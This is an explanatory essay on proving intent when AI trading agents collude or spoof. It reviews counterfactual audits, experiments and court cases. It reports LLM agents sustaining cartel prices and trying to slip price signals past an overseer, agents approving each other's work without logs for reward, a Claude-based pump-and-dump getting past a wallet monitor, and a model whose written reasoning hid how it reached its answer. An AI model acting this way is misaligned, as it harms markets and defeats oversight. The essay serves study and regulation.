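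Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output from its internal calculations. This can reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a user's answer of 4 to a maths problem that involved multiplying a cosine by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and confirmed the answer. When the researchers traced the calculation, they found that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get the 0.8.

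The investigator could analyse the cooperative's agent in a similar way, looking for signs that a planned sale influenced the buy order, even if the agent mentioned only the token's low price in its reasoning. If the model company had committed to the weights before the trade, the investigator could also show that the analysis was of the right model.

This kind of evidence is still hard to get because it requires access to the weights and a lot of expert work. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a clear result would need interpretation. If a planned sale influenced the buy order, the agent was probably not the investing agent described above, which had no plan to sell. But it could still be an honest dealer, since dealers routinely buy with a later sale in mind.

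## Can tests tell a manipulating or colluding agent from an innocent one?

If an agent's intent depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, an investigator can copy the agent, change one fact about its situation and see what the copy does. This is called counterfactual testing. Researchers have developed it mainly for collusion, which economists define by how firms would react to events that may never happen.

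### Why high prices don't show collusion

Suppose two shops each charge $1.81 for an item that costs them $1.00, when competition would normally bring the price down to about $1.47. They may be running a cartel, holding prices up together to share the profit a monopolist would earn. But they could also arrive at the same price by misjudging their customers or by always adding 81 cents to the cost.

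A cartel survives because its members would punish cheating. Each shop could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, so prices stay high only if the other's response would make undercutting unprofitable. While neither shop undercuts, an observer sees no punishment.

Experiments with AI agents often lack this evidence. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two agents settled on an average price of $1.80 in all ten runs of a pricing game, and that they often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars in their reasoning. This suggests collusion, but it doesn't show what either agent would have done if the other had cut its price.

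### Cutting the price in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, force a price cut to find out. In their pricing game, two firms set prices at the same time, see the results and repeat. Each unit costs $1.00 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone, is about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. The test has four steps:

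1. Pause the market and copy everything in it, including the past prices, each agent's history and notes, and the random draws still to come.
2. In the copy, replace one firm's next price with a lower one, for one period only.
3. Let the original and the copy continue with the same random draws.
4. Compare the other firm's prices in the two markets.

Suppose both firms charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them cuts its price to $1.63. In the next period, its rival charges $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original. The response is:

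(1.81 − 1.63) ÷ (1.81 − 1.63) = 1

The rival has matched the whole cut. If it had kept its price at $1.81 in the copy, the response would be 0.

A response above 0 isn't enough to show punishment. Even a firm that cares only about this period's profit follows a cut part of the way, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. In this game, such a firm follows by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and they also check whether the cut pays. The table shows what the firm that cut its price would earn per potential customer, if it goes back to $1.81 after one period and its rival responds for one period:

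| Rival's response | Period of the cut | Next period | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7¢ | 32.8¢ | +3.9¢ |
| Follows by 0.43 of the cut, to $1.73 | 36.7¢ | 28.6¢ | −0.3¢ |
| Matches the cut, at $1.63 | 36.7¢ | 23.0¢ | −5.9¢ |

Without the cut, it would have earned 32.8¢ in both periods. A full match therefore makes cheating clearly unprofitable.

Tran and Yu add three checks, including placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, such as one that trades alone or one told to care only about the current period. If the placebos' prices or profits also look like a cartel's, such prices or profits can't be evidence of a cartel.

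Another check multiplies every price and cost by ten. Any real strategy, competitive or collusive, should then produce prices ten times higher. One trained agent appeared to be competing but was following a fixed rule of charging its cost plus 50 cents. At a cost of $1.00 it charged $1.50, which was close to the competitive price, but at a cost of $10.00 it charged $10.50, when the competitive price was $14.73.

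Finally, the test should catch the positive controls, which are agents known to punish price cuts. When Tran and Yu told the model Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a period at the competitive price, its response was 1.72 and the cut lost money.

### The same profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu used the audit to study what agents learn from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for profitable choices. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, against two scripted rivals. The copying rival always charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period. The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself. These are the results from the first training run with each rival:

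| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the cheating rival |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a 10% cut | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of the cut on the cutter's profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The last row covers nine periods and is in units of one period's competitive profit.

Nobody could tell the two pairs apart by their prices or profits. But in one pair either firm could have gained by cheating, while in the other a firm that cut its price by 10% would have lost money. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both charged $2.00, and the test correctly identified which one was enforcing the price.

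The agents behave differently because they trained against different rivals. The copying rival never cut its price first, so the agent trained against it learned that its own cuts would backfire but never learned to respond to a rival's cuts. The cheating rival cut its price often, and the agent trained against it learned to match those cuts because doing so was immediately profitable.

Results varied when Tran and Yu trained nine agents against the cheating rival from different random starting points. Four pairs enforced the high price, two of them narrowly. In three pairs, the firms matched a 10% price cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the other two, the firms undercut each other until the high price collapsed. With only nine runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

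Even the four successful pairs enforced the price weakly. Price cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable, and only larger ones reliably lost money. One reason is that $2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both firms can gain from a slightly lower price.

It is debatable whether this should count as punishment. The agents trained against the cheating rival also followed price rises in full, so they were copying the last price they had seen. Tran and Yu count any response as enforcement if it is large enough and cheating is unprofitable, regardless of the rule that produces the response. This is a sensible test of whether customers face a lasting cartel, but it doesn't show that the agent was trying to discipline its rival.

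Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, apply a stricter standard by calculating the best possible way to cheat against each program. They studied 1,024 pairs of simpler learning programs in a similar pricing game. The programs appeared to deter cheating, since a standard one-period price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs, but the best way to cheat raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs hadn't found it because they had stopped exploring. Tran and Yu's four pairs would probably fail this standard too, because small price cuts were profitable.

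### Models that had no special training

Tran and Yu also tested nine language models in the pricing game, giving them only a prompt. Only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm looking only at current profit would have matched 0.37 of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

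Another test of GPT-5.2 comes close to measuring intent. Its agents kept written plans, and in one of the two cartel-like sessions an agent planned to match a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu restored that session with the same prices, history and plans, but changed the objective to count only the current period's profit. The response to a rival's cut fell from about 1 to 0.40, roughly what current profit alone would justify. GPT-5.2 had therefore matched cuts for the sake of later profits, not merely to follow the plan. This is strong evidence for that session, but it comes from only four forced cuts.

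The other models' high prices mostly came from rules that ignored the market. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, multiplying the currency by ten shifted the relative prices of six of the seven models. In a separate simulated securities market, two copies of Qwen3-8B placed orders of nearly the same size whether there was little other trading or a lot. As a result, they seemed to compete fiercely when there was little and to hold back more than a cartel would when there was a lot.

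The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior, as they also were in Lee and Park's pricing experiment. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, and the markets were simple. Tran and Yu tested no agents with tools and no leading models from companies other than OpenAI. A test that forces a cut for only one period would miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating.

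### Collusion in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used a market closer to an exchange. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions the sellers could send each other messages. In others, they also received a warning that an overseer was watching, or a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their profit margins were too low.

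| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and the chief executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and the threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. They have good evidence that sellers tried to coordinate. Another model scored the sellers' private reasoning for attempted coordination, and the scores were higher when sellers could send messages. When the overseer limited sellers to five characters as a punishment, some tried to signal prices with symbols such as a downward arrow.

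The evidence for a working cartel is much weaker. The average price with messages was 52 cents above the competitive level, well within the margin of error. Sellers who could exchange messages earned less than those who couldn't, although that difference is also uncertain. The threat raised prices by almost $6, but it included a statement that management was tracking their average price. Each seller therefore had a reason to hold out for a higher price, even if it didn't expect the others to cooperate. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the high prices.

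Tran and Yu's method could help settle the question. An investigator could copy the auction, make one seller ask for $89 and see whether the others respond by undercutting it.

### What an investigator has to copy

A test like this requires the exact agent, with the same model, program, prompt and tools. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that an auditor can examine a trained algorithm's responses without its source code or training data, but still needs access to the algorithm itself. If the model company has retired or changed the model, the investigator may be unable to run the test.

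The agent's memory matters just as much. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code. They were supposed to approve work only after seeing a complete log, but the message channel was too small to carry one. A reward favoured approval, and pairs began approving each other's work without seeing a complete log. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point, then resumed from it with one thing changed.

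After the agents learned that the reward had stopped, they still approved each other's work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Cahyono also wiped their memory, the figure fell to 0% for all three. An investigator who restored only the model and the prompt would have found nothing wrong.

The sampling should also be repeatable, so that chance doesn't produce differences between the copies. Tran and Yu checked this by running pairs of copies without forcing any change. When they ran a model on their own machines, the copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. Through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, the copies agreed in only 23% to 45% of calls. Such disagreement adds noise but doesn't favour either result, so the investigator can compensate with more runs.

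### A test for the cancelled order

The cooperative's investigator could restore the agent to its state just before it placed the 400-unit order and connect copies of it to a simulated exchange. The investigator would change one thing about the market for each set of copies, rather than add an odd sentence to the agent's input.

The previous section compared an investing agent, whose goal is to own the tokens, with a spoofing agent, whose goal is to sell its own at a higher price. The investigator also has to consider an honest dealer, which buys in order to sell later, because spoofing can look like dealing. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes research in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as ordinary market-making.

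| Change in the copy | Investing agent | Honest dealer | Spoofing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has already sold its 50 units for the day | Places the buy order | Places it, perhaps for fewer units | Doesn't place it |
| Other traders can't see the order | Places it | Places it | Doesn't place it |
| The bad news never arrives | Keeps the order open | Keeps it open, or moves it with the price | Cancels it |
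| Another trader sells the agent 100 units | Keeps the rest open | Keeps the rest open, perhaps at a new price | Cancels the rest |

If the copies behave like the investing agent in every row, the order probably didn't depend on misleading anyone. If they drop the order only when they have nothing left to sell, the agent was buying with a sale in mind, which is normal for a dealer.

If the agent drops the order when other traders can't see it, it wanted others to see the order. That could still be innocent, because a visible order can attract sellers. The test in the last row helps separate the two explanations. An agent that wanted sellers should keep its order in place when one appears, whereas a spoofing agent would cancel before it had to buy any more. An agent that drops hidden orders and also cancels when sellers appear would be very hard to explain as an investor.

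The investigator should run many copies of each version. Suppose 120 of 200 unchanged copies place the order, but only 30 of 200 do when other traders can't see it. The gap is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so it can't plausibly be due to chance. If only 2 of the 200 unchanged copies place the order, the original agent's behavior was an unlikely outcome, and the investigator won't learn much from this comparison. The investigator could then start the copies just after the order and test only the cancellation.

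Tran and Yu's checks also apply here. The investigator could run the same tests on one copy instructed to spoof and another instructed to invest. If the tests can't separate those two, the investigator can't conclude much from them about the cooperative's agent. To look for a fixed habit, the investigator could split each token into ten, so that the same order would be 4,000 units at $10. If an agent still ordered 400, its habit would be tied to the number of units.

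The simulated exchange is the weakest part of this design, because it has to react to orders as the real market would. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which compares trading programs and language models on identical market paths, uses Nasdaq data to fit how its simulated market reacts. But it has no independent record of which orders were manipulative, so it can't check its results against known cases.

### Manipulation across many requests

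The tests above concern one agent and a few orders. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows how a scheme can spread across several agents and many requests, each of which may look acceptable. The researchers put ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, on a simulated exchange in roles such as large investor, promoter and retail trader. In half of the eight runs, a wallet checked every financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it. Flagged requests could still go through, and the wallet didn't control the agents' messages.

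In one run, the large investor created a token called MOON, kept 35 million units and privately asked the promoter to stir up interest. The promoter bought some, publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, and privately planned when to sell. A retail trader then bought 1.8 million units, citing the promoter's claim. The wallet flagged the launch and the promoter's purchase but let both through.

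When the large investor and the promoter tried to sell in the next round, the wallet blocked them. It blocked the large investor four more times in rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 it flagged a similar request but did not block it, and by the end of that round the large investor's 35 million units were gone and its cash had risen by about $17,000. The wallet checked each request largely on its own, so the five earlier blocks did not prevent the sale once one request got through.

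The wallet labelled 2,878 requests as possible misconduct across the four runs that used it, and blocked 503 of them. It blocked 46% of suspected pump-and-dump requests (buying and promoting an asset to sell it at an inflated price), but only 11% of suspected coordinated manipulation and none of the 41 suspected cases of spoofing. The labels were the wallet's own guesses, so these figures don't show how much real misconduct it missed.

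Li and colleagues count trading as spoofing only if the trader places an order they don't want filled, then cancels it after other traders react or the order book changes in response. The cooperative's investigator therefore needs data on the market's reaction as well as the agent's log.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents would do this by themselves, because the agents were instructed to run such schemes as part of their roles. The records also don't link each request to a particular account change or show that the retail trader lost money. That trader sold half its MOON before the large investor sold its holdings.

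Splitting a scheme among agents also makes it harder to test. Suppose one agent places the 400-unit buy order because a second agent recommended the token, and the second agent then sells 40 units. Copies of the buyer might place the order in every version of the test, as an investor would, because the buyer is in fact trying to acquire the tokens. The investigator would have to copy both agents together and check whether the second still recommends the token when it has none to sell.

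### Does a good result carry over to other markets?

To test a disputed order, an investigator needs to try only variations on the moment the agent placed it. Claiming that the agent does or doesn't tend to manipulate requires evidence about markets the investigator hasn't tried, and several results suggest caution about such claims.

In one experiment, Tran and Yu forced some agents to wage price wars during training, to see whether they would learn to punish cheating. One of them did, but only early in a session. When its rival cut its price 20% below the usual $2.00 in period 3, the price war cost the rival almost four periods' competitive profit. The same cut in period 51 cost it only 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. The prompt showed the period number, and the training sessions lasted only 16 periods. An investigator who tested only period 51 would have badly underestimated how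 harshly this agent could punish.

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained agents. Sixteen of them then opened at exactly $1.34 in at least 97% of sessions, although none had done so before. A test result may therefore not apply after the operator edits the prompt.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on its partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their simple programs with partners from other training runs, prices fell most of the way back to the competitive level, and the extra margin shrank by 80%. Cahyono found that language models can behave differently. While the reward was still in place, a colluding agent often led a newcomer to collude too, even when the newcomer was a different model.

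A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If copies of the agent repeatedly spoof in a realistic market, the agent will spoof in at least those conditions. If they never spoof, the right conditions may not have come up, or the agent may have recognised the test. A developer who knows the scenarios could also train the agent to pass them, so the investigator should keep some of them secret.

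The number of tests also limits what they can show. If an agent doesn't spoof in any of 300 randomly chosen markets, its true spoofing rate in such markets is probably below 1%. But an agent with 50 chances a day and a rate just under 1% would still spoof about once every two days.

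## How do courts and regulators judge intent when software made the trade?

Suppose tests on copies of the cooperative's agent show that it drops the 400-unit order when other traders can't see it, and cancels it as soon as a seller appears. The legal consequences depend on where the agent traded. American rules on spoofing require proof that somebody intended to cancel the order. In the EU and the UK, an order can break the civil rules on market abuse by giving a false signal, whatever anyone intended.

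None of these legal systems treats an AI agent as a person whom a regulator could fine or a prosecutor could charge. If a rule requires intent, the regulator has to find it in a human or a firm, such as the operator or the cooperative.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Markets | Operative words | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Futures exchanges and other venues registered with the US derivatives regulator | "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent to cancel |
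| Rule 180.1 under the same Act | Futures, and commodities sold between states | "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative device | Recklessness is enough |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Securities | "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others" | Purpose |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Securities | "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" | Intent or, in the federal appeals courts, recklessness |
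| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 (EU and UK versions) | Shares, bonds and other financial instruments | "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" | None |
| EU Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), Article 91 | Crypto tokens | The same words | None |

American fraud rules require a state of mind called "scienter", which in many cases includes recklessness. Ashton describes recklessness as a conscious decision to take an unreasonable risk. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said in 2013 guidance that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. An operator who suspected that its agent was placing deceptive orders and let it continue might therefore avoid liability under the spoofing provision but not under Rule 180.1.

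Prosecutors can also charge spoofing as fraud, but they still have to prove that a person meant to defraud someone. Three former JPMorgan traders argued on appeal that their spoof orders hadn't misrepresented any essential part of a bargain. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in August 2025 in *United States v. Smith*, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

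The European rules cover orders as well as completed trades, expressly including cancellations and algorithmic trading. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a trader can defend an order that gave a misleading signal by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, requires only legitimate reasons. Intent still matters in criminal cases. EU countries must make serious, intentional manipulation a crime, and the main British offence also requires an intention to create a false impression.

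Even the European test depends partly on purpose. An order for 400 units is a true signal of demand if whoever placed it wants 400 units, so to prove the signal false, a regulator has to show that the order wasn't genuine. It can usually show this from the order's size, how long it stayed open and what the trader did next, without establishing who planned it.

### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

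The leading American case involved software that did what its owner wanted. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia used two programs he had commissioned from the programmer Jeremiah Park. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a program would place a small order to sell above the market price, then much larger orders to buy. The large orders made demand look strong to other traders, and the price rose until somebody bought from Coscia. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy back at a lower price.

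A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. A panel of three appeal judges affirmed the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017).

Evidence from the exchanges' records showed that other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The jury also heard from other traders in the same markets.

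Coscia replied that the orders were real, that many people had traded at the prices offered, and that traders cancel orders all the time. These points have some merit. We would also expect a low fill rate from an honest dealer who constantly changes prices.

The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to fill them. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the appeals court found these cancellation criteria consistent with a program "specifically designed to cancel" the large orders if they risked being filled.

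Park, the programmer, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market (Cleary Gottlieb, *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction*, 2017). At the appeal hearing, Judge Ripple pointed to this testimony as critical to showing what Coscia intended (Law360, *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown*, 2017).

Coscia also argued that the definition of spoofing was too vague, since ordinary traders place orders that they will cancel in some circumstances. The court answered that a lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas a spoofer never intends anyone to fill it. Coscia's program also cancelled in response to events, but one of those events was the start of a real trade, which is what an honest buyer wants. The test in the previous section, in which another trader sells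 the agent 100 units, checks for the same behaviour.

Much of this evidence could exist for an AI agent. If an operator's prompt told the agent to place decoy orders, the prompt would serve the same purpose as Park's testimony, and an attestation that covered the prompt's hash could prove that the agent was using it at the time. But the operator may have written only "get a good price", and a language model has no written cancellation rule for an expert to read out in court. The kind of evidence that came from Coscia's code would then have to come from testing copies of the agent.

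A company that sells trading agents may be harder to convict than the person who uses one, because writing a tool that someone else uses to spoof doesn't show that the programmer shared the plan. Jitesh Thakkar's firm wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a trader who later admitted spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

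### *Quoine v. B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

The *Quoine* case arose from automated trades on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a dealer on the exchange, used a trading program written by its director, Maxime Boonen. If the program couldn't get enough price data, it offered to sell ether tokens for 10 bitcoins each. In April 2017, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoins, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's usual supply of orders. Quoine's software then forced some customers to buy ether at the best available price, which was B2C2's offer, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

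One of Quoine's defences was unilateral mistake, a rule that can cancel a contract if one side was mistaken and the other knew it. Two programs had made these contracts, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. Four of the five appeal judges decided that the programmer's knowledge mattered. They upheld the ruling that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

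WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* summarises the test as whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered what he knew from then until the contract was made.

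They found that Boonen had no actual knowledge of a mistake. Asia Law Network adds that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform worked, and the rule does not cover that kind of mistake.

According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority looked to the programmer because an algorithm stays within the limits the programmer sets and generally does only what it was programmed to do. This made sense for B2C2's program because Boonen had typed the number 10, knew when the program would use it, and could explain why it was there.

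The reasoning works less well for the cooperative's agent. The model company trained the weights, another developer may have written the loop, the operator assembled the inputs and the cooperative wrote the mandate, but none of them typed "buy 400, then cancel". The model's training may even have ended before the token existed.

The programmer's knowledge is useful evidence of intent only if the programmer can predict the program's behaviour from its code. With language models, random word choice is only part of the problem. Even if a fixed seed and careful engineering make a model give the same output every time it gets the same input, its developer may have no idea what it will do in a new market.

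The longer period in the appeal judgment helps somewhat. Suppose the agent had placed and cancelled five large orders in the week before the dispute, each time just before a sale, and the operator had read the logs. The operator would then have known about this pattern before the 400-unit order, even though nobody had programmed it.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have relied more on what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices. In a passage that Ashton quotes, he wrote that the law must adapt to algorithms and AI so as to reach the results that "reason and justice would lead one to expect". In the cooperative's case, a court taking that approach would ask what an honest trader would have made of the three orders. But *Quoine* is a contract case about knowledge of another party's mistake, so a court deciding whether someone meant to manipulate a market could borrow its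 reasoning but wouldn't have to follow it.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a program could discover manipulation when its builder had given it no strategy. The simulated market had one stock and 900 ordinary traders, whose trades depended on the stock's underlying value, recent price trends and chance. The program had 800 opportunities to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing.

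Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm began with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions each and ran every list in the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists, replaced most of the others with recombined and randomly altered versions, and repeated the process 1,500 times, for a total of 15 million market runs.

The winning list of trades began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then kept buying, so the price continued to rise after the program had mostly stopped buying. The program sold its shares to them at the higher prices. Mizuta calls this "nothing but market manipulation", although the builder had asked only for profit.

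Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that did not react to the program's trades. This resembles backtesting, the common practice of testing a strategy on historical prices. The program now bought when the stock was priced below its underlying value, an ordinary investment strategy. The search couldn't find a strategy that profited from moving the price, because the program's trades had no effect on it.

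The experiment shows that unplanned manipulation is possible, but not how likely it is. Mizuta ran the full search only once. The simulated traders could give trends up to 100 times as much weight as the stock's value, which made them easy to influence. They also behaved identically in every run unless the program's trades affected them, so the search could fit its trades to that one market. The program could not have learned to spoof, because it traded immediately at the best available price and never had an open order to cancel.

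According to Mizuta, the legal scholar Gregory Scopino argued that under existing American rules, a person who builds a trading program without meaning to manipulate the market may not be responsible if the program manipulates it at its own discretion. Mizuta adds that this could leave nobody responsible. Ashton uses the term "hard AI crime", from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, for harmful conduct that a program learned without instructions and that would be a crime if a person did it with the necessary intent.

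Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) argues that intent tests can fail when an AI system acts for reasons that neither its builder nor its user can explain or predict. Courts infer intent from a person's conduct, words and reasons, but in these cases evidence about the builder or user may reveal nothing about why the system acted. A rule that requires intent then fails to cover the harm. Bathaee suggests that courts apply the usual intent tests when a person closely supervises a system and can understand it, and give more weight to whether the person was careless in deploying it the more opaque and independent the system is.

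Intent would be hard to judge even if the software were not opaque. Investigators could read every trade on Mizuta's winning list and still find no guilty plan in the builder's mind, because there wasn't one. Ashton similarly argues that proving the algorithm's intent would not prove its owner's, although it might be useful evidence of what the owner knew.

### Recklessness and the duty to supervise

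The usual reply is that existing law can already hold people liable when they let a machine do the harm. Someone who builds or uses an agent to manipulate a market is guilty in the same way as someone who uses any other tool to do it. Under the rule of wilful blindness, a person who deliberately avoids learning an inconvenient fact may also be treated as knowing it. An operator who noticed a string of cancelled orders and then stopped reading the logs could not safely claim ignorance.

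A person who knowingly helps someone else commit a crime can be guilty as an accessory, but Ashton points out that this normally requires the other party to have committed a crime. A program can't commit one, so it seems its owner can't be guilty as its accessory.

Regulators can enforce rules on supervision without proving that anyone intended harm. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody suspected a scheme, but the SEC still imposed a $12 million penalty because Knight didn't have the controls that SEC rules require of brokers with direct access to a market.

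In May 2026, SEC Chairman Atkins applied the same principle to AI, telling technologists that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

This reply to Scopino and Bathaee works fairly well for a bank or broker that runs its own agents. It is much weaker for the cooperative, because most American supervision duties apply only to firms that must register with a regulator, and the operator of a treasury agent may not have to. Brokers that let customers connect outside agents also disclaim any role in supervising those agents.

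Recklessness also leaves a gap, because it requires awareness of the risk. An operator that never tests its agent knows less about the risks than one that tests it and finds a problem. Wilful blindness covers an operator that avoids testing because it suspects a problem, but not one that never thought of the risk. A legal duty to test would cover both cases.

### Three remedies and the evidence they need

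The EU's civil rules already base liability on the effect of orders, so there is no need to decide whether a software agent can intend anything. The rules also give the person behind the orders a reason to prevent misleading ones. However, this approach can also catch honest traders, because their orders move prices too. A fund that places a genuine order for 400 units and cancels it ten minutes later leaves much the same record as a spoofer. The legitimate-reasons defence protects the fund only if it has kept evidence of its reasons.

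Mizuta favours requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. EU rules come close to this for investment firms, which must test their trading algorithms before using them and make sure they don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. Mizuta's comparison with backtesting suggests that a useful test needs a simulated market that responds to the agent's orders.

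A test certificate is useful in a dispute only if the firm can link it to the agent that traded. Attestation is most helpful here, because a regulator can compare the hashes of the program, prompt and model that were tested with the hashes of those in use on the day of the trade.

The remaining remedy is registration. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, already requires the employees mainly responsible for designing a firm's trading algorithms to register as securities traders. A "know your agent" rule, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, could require each agent to have an identifier, a version and a responsible person. This would help a regulator find the operator, but the register wouldn't show why the agent placed an order.

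Registration can also raise fears about trade secrets. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that automated traders register and keep their source code where officials could inspect it. Firms objected to giving officials access without a subpoena, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. Commitments could have reduced this conflict by letting firms keep their code private and reveal it only in an investigation.

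| Basis of liability | What the regulator has to show | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person's intent | Someone planned to mislead other traders | Prompts and messages from people, a complete list of runs, tests on copies of the agent |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of the risk and ran the agent anyway | Timestamped logs, and proof of who received them and when |
| Effect on the market | The orders gave a false signal | The exchange's order records; certified inputs if the trader claims a legitimate reason |
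| Failure to test or supervise | The firm skipped a required step | Test certificates with hashes that match the attested agent |
| Failure to register | An unregistered agent or firm placed the order | Signatures, and an attestation that ties the key to the program |

A proof of inference helps little in most of these cases. It matters mainly when people disagree about whether the model or a person chose the order. If a regulator relies on the order's effect, who chose it changes who might have to pay, but not whether the order sent a false signal.

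### Regulators' positions in late 2026

American regulators have mostly said that existing rules apply to agents, without saying how. On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agents that trade for retail investors (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves a broker of any duties, what liability developers bear, and when an agent or its developer must register. They also asked whether the SEC had studied AI models' ability to comply with market manipulation rules.

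According to the letter, brokers state in their disclosures that they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. This makes the chairman's principle hard to apply when a customer connects one company's model to an account at another, because it isn't clear which company has deployed the tool.

The lawmakers asked the SEC for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no public reply by 13 August. The SEC may have answered privately. The lawmakers belong to the minority party, so they can't compel a reply.

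In October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and warned that guidance might come too late (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

The CFTC (2026) scheduled a public forum on AI and agentic finance for 28 October, the first in a series. Its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach that would consider the risks and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The headline of a Risk.net article, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, suggests that Selig also expects formal rules.

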